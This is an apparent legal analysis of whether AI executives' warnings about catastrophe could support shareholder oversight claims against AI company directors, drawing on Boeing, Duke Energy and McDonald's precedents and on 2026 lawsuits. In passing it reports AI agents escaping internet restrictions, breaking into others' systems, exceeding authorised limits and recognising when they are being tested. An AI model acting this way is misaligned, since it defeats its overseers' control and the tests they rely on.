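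The chief executive's lawyers would probably say that he was giving an opinion about the industry, which is accurate for most of the statements. That defence is weaker when his own company is building what he is warning about. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If Amodei warned about self-improving AI in general, he would also be describing his own company's plans.

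If the chief executive was calling for regulation, his call is good evidence that he wanted somebody to deal with the danger. But he was also admitting that existing safeguards were not enough, and a shareholder would ask why the company did not adopt the proposed rules on its own. Mowshowitz understands the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That position is compatible with good faith, because an executive can honestly believe that slowing down alone would let less careful companies take the market and make nobody safer.

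The chief executive could also say that the warnings were marketing, meant to make the product sound powerful. This would undermine the claim that he knew of a real danger, but it would also mean telling a judge that he misled the public about whether his product might kill people. He would invite lawsuits from investors and, in California, a penalty under SB 53 if the statements were materially misleading. An outside director can make the same argument with much less risk. She can testify that she always thought the chief executive's warnings were marketing, and if the judge believes her, the shareholder loses much of his evidence that she took the danger seriously.

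The defendants' best argument is that warning the public about a danger is the opposite of disregarding it. People who have decided to ignore a problem usually keep quiet about it or deny it. Walmart's directors, for example, let the company sue the Justice Department over what the law required, which Laster took as a sign that they thought they knew better than their regulators. A judge should give credit to an executive who instead publishes his worries and invites outside evaluators into the company.

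A chief executive who publicly warns of a catastrophe has not hidden the danger, but he also owes the company an effort to prevent it. If he does nothing, the warning proves that he knew of the danger, whereas if he acts and the effort fails, it helps to show that he was trying.

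## What must a board do after a warning?

Directors who respond to a warning in good faith will normally defeat a red-flag claim, even if they acted slowly, spent little or failed to fix the problem, because people who are trying to solve a problem are not consciously neglecting their duty. After a disaster, a judge will therefore care more about what the board did once it learned of a specific danger than about how frightening the chief executive's warnings were.

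### Coal ash in the Dan River

Duke Energy, the largest US electricity provider, stored toxic coal ash in unlined ponds. On February 2, 2014, a pipe broke beneath a pond in North Carolina and released 27 million gallons of ash slurry and wastewater into the Dan River. A station manager had recommended a $20,000 camera inspection in 2011 and again in 2012, but the company never inspected the pipe. Duke's subsidiaries pleaded guilty to nine environmental misdemeanours and paid $102 million in fines.

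The directors had known for more than a year that the ponds were leaking. In December 2012 an executive told a board committee that metals had reached the groundwater. In August 2013 the full board saw twenty-two slides about the ponds, including a line about allegations that the seepage was illegal. Shareholders argued that the directors had learned of the violations and done nothing.

A majority of the Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument in *City of Birmingham Retirement and Relief System v. Good* (2017). Justice Seitz pointed to the rest of the slides, which described groundwater monitoring, repairs, plans for closing ponds, and corrective action at three sites where the pollution might reach neighbours. Managers were also negotiating a settlement with the state regulator. The proposed fine was only $99,000, but Duke expected to spend $4 million to $5 million carrying out similar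 terms across North Carolina. In Seitz's view, directors who hear about a problem and the steps being taken to deal with it have not consciously ignored it. The shareholders had also failed to connect the board to the missed inspection.

Strine dissented because he thought the same facts supported an inference that Duke's strategy was to break environmental law and rely on a friendly regulator. The state's governor had worked for Duke for twenty-eight years, and the company and its donors had spent more than $1.4 million to influence the state's politics. Strine pointed out that experienced managers rarely admit to a plan to break the law. The law firm Morris James (2017) wrote in its note on the case that minutes showing directors learning of misconduct will nearly always contain a promise to correct it, and that a judge cannot easily tell from minutes whether anyone meant it.

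An AI developer's directors would benefit from the majority's approach. If a report on escaped agents lists better network isolation as work under way, a shareholder will find it hard to argue that the directors ignored the escape, even if the work turns out to have been superficial. The shareholder would need more evidence, such as a later memo to the directors showing that nobody had started the work.

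### Failed efforts that still counted

Three days after the Duke ruling, Glasscock dismissed a suit against Citigroup's directors in *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension & Retirement System v. Corbat* (2017). Regulators had ordered the bank to fix its controls against money laundering, and the shareholders alleged that the directors had let it fall short of those orders for years. The orders were much better red flags than Krugman's column about the housing market, because they identified failings inside Citigroup. But the directors had received reports on the bank's efforts to comply, and Glasscock did not infer bad faith from the inadequacy of those efforts.

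Laster's March 2023 ruling, which dismissed oversight claims against McDonald's directors, is probably the most helpful to a board that has responded badly to a warning. In 2018 employees had filed a wave of coordinated harassment complaints with the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. Fairhurst, the head of human resources, was also accused of harassing staff, conduct that Laster called "the most vibrant of red flags" (Sherry, 2023). The D&O Diary's *Breach of Duty of Oversight Claims Against McDonald's Directors Dismissed* (2023) reports that the directors gave Fairhurst one last chance after a 2018 incident and fired him a year later. They also worked with managers on new policies and training, and on support for franchise owners.

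Laster treated giving the head of human resources a last chance as a business judgment, even though it looks like a serious mistake. He dismissed the claims although employees had continued to complain. "Whether the response fixed the problem is not the test," he wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Delaware Court Dismisses Shareholder Suit over McDonald’s Sexual Harassment Policies* (2023). Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*, a law firm's note, suggests that the ruling should calm fears that Delaware had made oversight claims too easy. The directors still had to respond. Goodwin (2023), another law firm, notes that oversight duties extend beyond mission-critical risks, so a board cannot ignore a red flag because it concerns a secondary part of the business.

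TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, agreed in 2017 to a federal order about how it marketed credit scores. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused it of violating the order, and shareholders later sued the directors. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (2024), because the board had monitored the company's attempts to comply and the shareholders had not shown bad faith. *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a guide for directors from the law firm MoFo, cites the case as a warning that a board may still be liable if it sets up reporting channels and then neglects them, which is a fair account of the law even though TransUnion's directors won.

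### Boeing after the first crash

Boeing's directors had a much clearer warning and did much less. On October 29, 2018, a new 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS, which depended on a single fragile sensor, had repeatedly forced the plane's nose down.

Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, traced the board's response through emails, agendas and minutes. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the directors a week after the first 737 MAX crash and told them the fleet was safe. On November 12 the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software from airlines and pilots. A director forwarded a summary of the article to Muilenburg, who told the board the report was false. The directors first met about the crash on November 23, in an optional call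 with no minutes. At their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they delayed any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished or the board thought one appropriate. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

After the first crash, federal regulators estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal accident every two to three years if it was not corrected. Boeing's analysis matched this estimate, but managers did not brief the directors on the danger, and the directors never pressed them about it.

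Before the crash, the board also had no regular way to learn about such dangers. None of its committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and the internal group that reviewed safety complaints had no channel for reporting to the board. Boeing's lawyers argued that the directors had tracked the plane's federal certification. Zurn replied that the directors did so to follow production schedules and expected revenue, and that complying with regulations did not prove the board was monitoring safety. An AI developer could likewise publish the safety framework that California requires while its directors pay no attention to safety.

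Zurn allowed both a reporting-system claim and a red-flag claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The directors' own words helped persuade her that they had known they were falling short. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting an entire meeting to quality. He reminded fellow director David Calhoun that board meetings at Medtronic, where both had been directors, used to begin with product safety. Calhoun later said publicly that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. On the facts before her, he knew both statements were false, and Zurn took them as evidence that he knew what the board should have been doing.

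A boast like Calhoun's could damage an AI company's directors more than a warning like Amodei's. If a director tells an interviewer that the board reviews every major model before release, he shows that he knows what proper oversight involves. A shareholder can then ask for the minutes of those reviews.

According to JD Supra, the Boeing case ended in a $237.5 million settlement. No court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

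### Questions, decisions and follow-up

A board is in a much stronger position if its records show what the directors asked about a warning, what they decided, and who checked that the decisions were carried out. Delaware judges have not drawn a checklist from these cases, however, and Zurn denied that she was writing one.

Suppose a developer's head of testing tells the board in June that a new model can often tell when it is being tested, so its good test results may mean little. The directors ask how often this happens and learn that nobody knows. They hire an outside laboratory to find out, and postpone the release until it reports. In July the laboratory finds nothing alarming and the board approves the release. In September the model causes a disaster that the laboratory failed to foresee. The directors have almost certainly not acted in bad faith. They would probably avoid liability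 even if they had chosen a mediocre laboratory or given it too little time.

The directors' position would be much worse if they had ordered the study in June and then approved the release in July without asking for the results. Ordering the study would show that they understood the problem, and they would have to explain why they went ahead without knowing what it found.

Minutes can make it easy or hard to prove which of these two stories is true. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) compares two ways to record a discussion. In the weaker one, the technology chief gives an update and the directors take no action. In the stronger one, directors ask about a backlog in checking a model, request written answers within thirty days, and schedule a follow-up for November. The stronger record would help the directors a great deal, provided that they read the answers. The three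 lawyers acknowledge that Delaware courts have not issued a final ruling on AI oversight.

Gaps in the records can count against directors, as they did in the Walmart case. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes Zurn drawing the same inference about Boeing. Sidley warns that if directors rely on heavily redacted records in a motion to dismiss, a judge could treat it as a motion for summary judgment, which would usually let the shareholder seek more evidence before the judge rules.

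How quickly the directors act matters too. Boeing's board took seven weeks to put the Lion Air crash on a formal agenda. If California law requires an AI developer to report an incident within fifteen days, the developer's directors would struggle to explain why they waited seven weeks to discuss it.

### Relying on experts and committees

Directors do not have to investigate a warning themselves. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, they may rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on outside experts if the company chose those experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within their competence. Meson, a corporate lawyer, points out that directors must make a good-faith effort to supervise the company's reliance on a language model, but need not know how the model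 produces its answers.

Directors lose the protection when they have good reason to doubt what they hear and choose not to ask. Muilenburg was in a good position to know whether the 737 MAX was safe, but he was defending it against detailed public reporting, and the board never checked what he told them. An AI company's directors could normally trust their head of security when she tells them that engineers have isolated the test machines. They would have much less excuse for accepting a chief executive's assurance that an escape was trivial if the head of security had described it as serious in her memo.

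Anthropic told investors in its prospectus about models that recognise when they are being tested, so its directors can rely less on test results. If they later approve a model mainly because it passed its tests, they would be wise to record how the testers dealt with that problem.

A board can give the work to a committee, but the committee has to do it. Kandi Technologies, an electric-vehicle company based in China and incorporated in Delaware, disclosed in 2014 that its financial controls were weak, partly because its audit committee was not supervising them properly, and promised to improve. In 2017 it announced that investors could not rely on most of its accounts since 2014. Laster allowed an oversight claim to proceed in *Hughes v. Hu* (2020). Kandi had an audit committee and an outside auditor, but the committee met only when securities law required it, and then only briefly. Kandi's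 public admission also made it hard for the directors to claim they didn't know about the weak controls. An AI developer that admits its safety testing is weak and then leaves the problem to an inactive committee would be in much the same position.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit foundation that controls the operating company, oversees safety and security across the business. It can require precautions, including halting the release of a model that the company could otherwise release. On safety questions, the operating company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out these terms in October 2025 when she agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring.

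After *Hughes v. Hu*, those powers will not protect the directors unless the committee uses them or at least seriously considers doing so. Minutes showing that its members questioned staff about the Hugging Face attack and checked on the repairs would help the directors more than the committee's charter would. A shareholder might have trouble getting those minutes, because Section 220 gives him a right to inspect his own company's records and the foundation may hold the minutes.

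### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations from July 23. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

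OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models if tools were involved. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

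These were much stronger responses than Boeing's. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence of good faith, since OpenAI found a fault in that model and gave up a product it was about to release. The September escape suggests that the August precautions were not enough, but McDonald's directors won even though the harassment complaints continued. Still, a second failure changes what the directors know. If they simply approve the same precautions again, a shareholder can argue that the directors no longer expected those precautions to work.

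It is unclear whether either board made any of these decisions. The companies announced the pauses as their own, and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came from a press report. This may matter little for a red-flag claim, because directors who learn that managers have already stopped the dangerous work may reasonably see no need to intervene. It matters more for a reporting-system claim, because Strine held in the Blue Bell case that monitoring by managers does not satisfy the board's own duty. OpenAI's directors would have a stronger defense if minutes showed that they received the test results and discussed when training could safely restart.

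A shareholder in Anthropic could point to an earlier decision that went the other way. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The previous version required board approval for changes to the policy, so the directors probably approved dropping the pledge.

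Dropping a voluntary pledge is not bad faith in itself, and Anthropic added safety roadmaps and risk reports to the policy when it dropped this one. It also made the change before its agents' breaches began in April, so the directors were not reacting to them. But the shareholder could use the decision to show that the directors had considered what to do if safeguards were inadequate and had accepted that the company might carry on. His point is weakened by Anthropic's decision to pause some of its riskier work that summer, after the pledge was gone.

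### When rivals would continue anyway

Directors who continued after a warning would probably argue that stopping alone would only help less careful rivals. If they honestly believe this and the company is acting lawfully, Delaware judges would normally treat a considered decision to continue as a business judgment, even if the judges thought it was a bad one.

Boeing's directors were also responding to a rival when they approved the 737 MAX in 2011, because customers were turning to the more efficient Airbus A320neo. According to three people at the meeting, no director asked how fitting larger engines to the old design would affect safety. Competition explains the directors' hurry, but they could not claim to have weighed it against a danger they had never discussed. An AI company's directors would need records showing that they had considered the specific warning as well as the competition.

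The argument that rivals never stop is strongest when a company must choose between developing the most powerful AI and leaving the field. Most red-flag claims would concern smaller choices. Disconnecting test machines from the internet, for example, might delay a launch by a week, which is unlikely to hand the industry to a competitor. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, soon after its August pause, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, after a pause of several weeks. A board that refused even a short delay on the grounds that its rivals never stop would have to explain why two of the leading developers had paused.

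The argument that a rival might have caused the same harm also fits poorly with a derivative suit, which concerns only the company's own losses. If the company's agents shut down a hospital network, the company's losses are no smaller because a rival's agents might have done the same a month later. The directors can reply that falling behind would also have been very costly for the company. That is a legitimate business reason, but the shareholder will look for evidence that the directors considered it at the time, not just after the disaster.

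Competition would not excuse a known violation of law, even if every other developer broke the same rule. Where the law leaves the choice to the directors, they can make the competition argument much more credible by attaching conditions to their decision. For example, they might vote in October to keep training a model despite a worrying report, but restrict its access to outside networks, ask for monthly test results, and agree on a result at which they would stop. A judge would very probably treat that vote as a business judgment. If the model reaches that result in December and the directors carry on without discussing it, the October vote will help the shareholder, because it proves the directors had recognised when they ought to stop.

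## How have executives' warnings been used in lawsuits so far?

The best-known lawsuits that quote AI executives' warnings come from nonprofit groups, state officials, paying subscribers and Elon Musk, and none of them is an oversight claim. The plaintiffs use the warnings to argue that AI is dangerous, that a company knew it, or that rivals made an illegal pact. A shareholder bringing an oversight claim could use some of the same evidence but would have to prove that particular directors knowingly neglected a duty, which is harder.

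### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

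The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a judge to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based on the complaint, lists five practices that the groups call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with health, safety or property that affects the general public.

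Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes AI executives on its opening pages. The plaintiff groups cite Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, Amodei's 25 percent estimate, Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and Zuckerberg's statement that humanity must keep control of superintelligence. For Google, they cite a DeepMind paper that mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 10, and two days later the groups cited its warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

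They use these quotations partly to prove what the defendants knew: "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems." But they also want the judge to accept that the warnings are true, and add that the companies "are not wrong". A shareholder suing a board could win without proving that AI might kill everyone, if the directors knew that a particular safeguard had failed and that they had a duty to fix it.

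The nonprofits may not need to prove knowledge for much of their case either. A company can commit an unlawful practice under California's statute without knowing it is unlawful. Knowledge matters more to the nuisance argument. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held lead paint manufacturers responsible because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous.

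The groups stretch some of the quotations. After citing Amodei's 2025 estimate, they write that "this threat" includes a large-scale biological attack, but their source for the biological attack is a July 2023 news report. They also claim that the companies put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on earth. The only number in their opening paragraphs is Amodei's 25 percent, which was not an estimate of extinction. Stretched quotations may do the groups little harm before a judge deciding whether agents that break into computers are a nuisance. They would hurt a shareholder more, because a shareholder's case depends on exactly what each director had learned.

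The groups use "Defendants" to refer to seven legal entities at five companies, as if all of them knew the same things. This wording would also cause trouble for a shareholder suing in Delaware, who cannot assume that even the directors of one company all knew the same things.

In CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs one of the four groups, complains that executives issue warnings and then "keep racing". The criticism is fair and may persuade a judge that the danger will continue without a court order, but continuing to race after a warning does not by itself prove bad faith.

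Suing before a disaster is also difficult, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical of the idea. Private plaintiffs can use California's law only if they have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association suing an insurer. A shareholder bringing an oversight claim would usually avoid this problem by suing after the company has suffered a loss.

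The nonprofits also cite a California law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. That could make it easier to hold a company responsible for what its agents do, and what the company has to pay could become the loss shareholders claim in a later derivative suit. The law would not help prove what the directors knew. As of November 13, according to Bot Mutiny, none of the companies had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

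### What Florida says Altman knew

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence and gross negligence, and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides and helped people plan shootings.

One section of the complaint is headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them", which resembles a red-flag claim. It begins with Altman's remark about the end of the world, then cites the guns, gold and gas masks he said he kept in case AI attacked. These statements have little to do with a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. Citigroup's shareholders had the same problem when they cited the Enron affair.

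Uthmeier has better evidence in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model it released in 2023. The company acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. He also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of a later model, GPT-4o, to beat Google by a day, that it cut months of safety testing to a single week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. Several of the people whose deaths or violence Uthmeier describes had used GPT-4o. If the allegations are true, Altman knew about a specific gap in that model's testing, and his views on extinction aren't needed to prove it.

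Florida also has an easier standard to meet than shareholders do. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. If Altman sincerely thought a week of testing was enough, but any careful executive would have realised it wasn't, Florida could collect penalties even though a shareholder's oversight claim against him would fail.

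The penalties could still give a shareholder a reason to sue. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, OpenAI would owe:

100,000 × $10,000 = $1 billion

The shareholder could then point to a loss to the company and a violation of the law, but he would still need to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

Some of Uthmeier's allegations concern the board directly. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, told the directors by email that the company was "going off the rails on its mission" and that safety came third. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured the directors that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4. They asked for proof and found that the panel had not approved some of those features. In both cases the directors allegedly received specific information, which Altman's 2015 joke did not give them.

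The complaints also help the directors who served at the time. Asking for proof was part of their job, and the board fired Altman in November 2023 after concluding that he had not been candid with it. OpenAI reinstated him within days and replaced most of the board, so a shareholder would have to show what the new directors knew about the complaints. Much of this account comes from a New Yorker article, and the shareholder would want the original emails and minutes.

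In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November. It also reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. These states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The order would address the kind of danger that executives warn about, although the injuries alleged in these cases came from conversations with a chatbot.

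### The judge who kept extinction out

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and the company of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Both men had spent years warning about AI, and Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear about its dangers.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to the Associated Press. But Musk still told the jury that he had "extreme concerns" and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the next year. While the jury was out of the room, the judge remarked that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same field. A Delaware judge might be just as sceptical of a chief executive who warns of catastrophe while building the technology.

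OpenAI asked the judge to exclude one of Musk's expert witnesses, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and described his views as "speculative" and "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of hypocrisy because Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

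The contradiction is embarrassing but smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's lawyers could accept that the risk of extinction deserves the world's attention and still object to expert testimony about it. Federal judges admit expert testimony only if it is reliable and helps the jury decide a disputed fact. The lawyers could argue that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, or that it has nothing to do with a promise about nonprofit status. But if OpenAI's directors called warnings of extinction alarmist in an oversight case, the shareholder suing them would certainly cite the warning Altman signed.

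Russell testified, at $5,000 an hour, about dangers ranging from job losses to chatbots that drive users into psychosis. The judge's limits may therefore have done more to keep his testimony relevant than to stop him from discussing AI's dangers. A shareholder suing in Delaware would also have to show that such testimony was relevant, although there would be no jury for frightening testimony to distract.

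Musk wanted damages and Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. A verdict on OpenAI's charitable promises could not settle whether its directors had ignored a safety risk. Altman was still running the company when the nonprofits sued in November.

Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying" and that the board lacked confidence in the information it received. Uthmeier quoted her in his complaint a few weeks later. He also used the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which had become public at the trial. In it, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

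A shareholder could quote the same testimony without waiting for discovery. McCauley's evidence would help the shareholder more against Altman, who may have breached his duty to report problems to the board, than against the directors. That would change if the directors realised they could not trust what Altman told them and did nothing.

### A call for caution as evidence of collusion

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying users across the country. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

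The subscribers' main evidence is the public exchange on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals within hours. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and called on the government to support a global effort. The employees seem to have meant this as a plea for regulation, but the subscribers present it as an early stage of the pact.

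Antitrust law requires an agreement, such as one to restrict output, and endorsing an essay does not amount to one. Musk's three-word reply did not commit his company to anything. Altman's comments are more useful to the subscribers because he promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators and wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption" before starting work. Amodei had been more careful and had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety, which shows that he saw the legal problem.

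Good intentions would be a weak defence of such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to let them justify the agreement by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies might argue that an agreement on safety tests differs from one that simply delays better products, but the case is a serious obstacle to a private pact to slow down.

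This matters to a board deciding how to respond to a warning, because directors who knowingly approve an illegal pact could breach their duty of loyalty, even if they do it to prevent a catastrophe. A company can avoid the problem by pausing on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the summer. The subscribers expressly accept that each company may slow its own work.

Four companies are now being sued both by subscribers, who accuse them of agreeing to slow down, and by nonprofits, who want a judge to stop them because they will not slow down enough. The companies could obey both courts, since a court-ordered freeze would not be a private agreement between rivals.

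### Why tobacco and oil are imperfect precedents

Plaintiffs in the major tobacco lawsuits tried to prove that companies had hidden what they knew. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, found in *United States v. Philip Morris* that cigarette makers had known for decades that smoking caused disease and had publicly denied it. The gap between their internal documents and their public statements was central to the finding of fraud. The largest companies had already agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

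Cities and states have made similar accusations against oil companies, alleging that the industry's own scientists predicted global warming decades ago while its advertising cast doubt on the science. Hawaii's Supreme Court allowed Honolulu to pursue such a case in 2023. But New York's attorney general lost a 2019 trial in which she accused Exxon of misleading investors about the costs of climate regulation.

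AI executives have warned of catastrophe in public. A plaintiff does not need a leaked memo to show that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has thought about the risk, but will struggle to argue that Amodei concealed it. Public knowledge of a risk can even help a defendant. Cigarette makers used to argue that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke anyway, and an AI company could make a similar argument about customers who had read the warnings. That argument would not work against a hospital patient who never used the product.

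Florida's complaint contrasts Altman's warnings about AI with OpenAI's advertising for ChatGPT, which presented it as safe for families. Another of its accusations more closely resembles the tobacco cases. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very powerful AI, but according to the complaint the team received only 1 or 2 percent, mostly on the oldest chips. If directors knew that the company wasn't keeping this public promise, a shareholder could use that much more effectively than a general warning.

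In 2023 the environmental group ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to bring a derivative claim against Shell's directors over their plans for climate change, a widely known danger. The judge refused, largely because he thought the directors had to balance many considerations and a court was badly placed to do it for them. English law did not require ClientEarth to prove bad faith, as Delaware law does in oversight cases, so a Delaware shareholder with similar evidence would probably find it even harder to succeed.

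### What a shareholder could reuse

The same quotation can be strong evidence in one lawsuit and weak evidence in another because the plaintiffs have to prove different things.

| Type of case | State of mind or agreement | Whose interests are at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofits' suit | Often none for an unlawful practice; knowledge of the hazard matters to the nuisance argument | The public |
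| Florida's claim for penalties | The defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive | Consumers in Florida |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | What OpenAI promised about its charitable mission | OpenAI's charitable purpose |
| Subscribers' antitrust suit | Rivals made an agreement; a safety motive is a poor defence | Paying users |
| Oversight claim | A director knew of a duty and consciously disregarded it | The company |

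People injured by an AI product can use executives' warnings more directly than a shareholder can. Axios points out that product liability depends heavily on whether a harm was foreseeable, and that punitive damages depend heavily on whether the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. The companies' lawyers would argue that the warnings were part of an honest effort to protect users. A jury could reject that argument and award large damages without deciding whether any outside director had acted in bad faith.

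These other cases may still produce the evidence a shareholder needs for an oversight claim. Florida or an injured user may be able to question witnesses under oath much sooner than a shareholder can. If their lawyers obtain a safety memo addressed to the board and it becomes public at trial, the shareholder can quote it.

The lawsuits also give directors specific allegations to investigate. OpenAI's board has almost certainly known since June of the allegation that the company cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week. An allegation is not proof, and directors who have it investigated and decide to fight the case are not ignoring it. But if the investigation confirmed that managers had skipped required tests, and the directors let them launch the next model in the same way, a shareholder would have a far stronger red flag than anything Altman said in 2015.

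## Would a complaint built on these statements survive?

A complaint that quotes only a chief executive's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would almost certainly fail, even after an accident. One that also points to a warning to the board and a broken law has a much better chance. But the shareholder also has to show that he is entitled to sue, that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue, and that the company suffered a loss.

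### Delaware and Texas

Alphabet and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties even when a shareholder sues elsewhere. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen sued thirteen Alphabet directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, in federal court in San Jose, California. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that Rosen accuses them of training AI on pirated data and people's voiceprints. The judge would still apply Delaware law to decide whether Rosen should have asked Alphabet's board to sue first.

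Rosen alleges that Alphabet's board ignored red flags and brought on a "tidal wave of litigation", according to Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. An Apple shareholder filed a similar suit in August, according to Konnath (2026), in *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Both plaintiffs accuse directors of breaking existing law, a claim that fits Delaware's doctrine more easily than one based on a warning about extinction. The result is still hard to predict, because no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May, when the lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*.

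Elon Musk's AI business, formerly a separate company called xAI, now belongs to SpaceX, and a SpaceX shareholder would face a very different obstacle. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and its bylaws stop anyone who owns less than 3 percent of the shares from bringing a derivative suit, according to Fortune (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* puts SpaceX's valuation at its June 2026 share offering at $1.77 trillion. A shareholder would therefore need:

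0.03 × $1,770 billion ≈ $53 billion in stock

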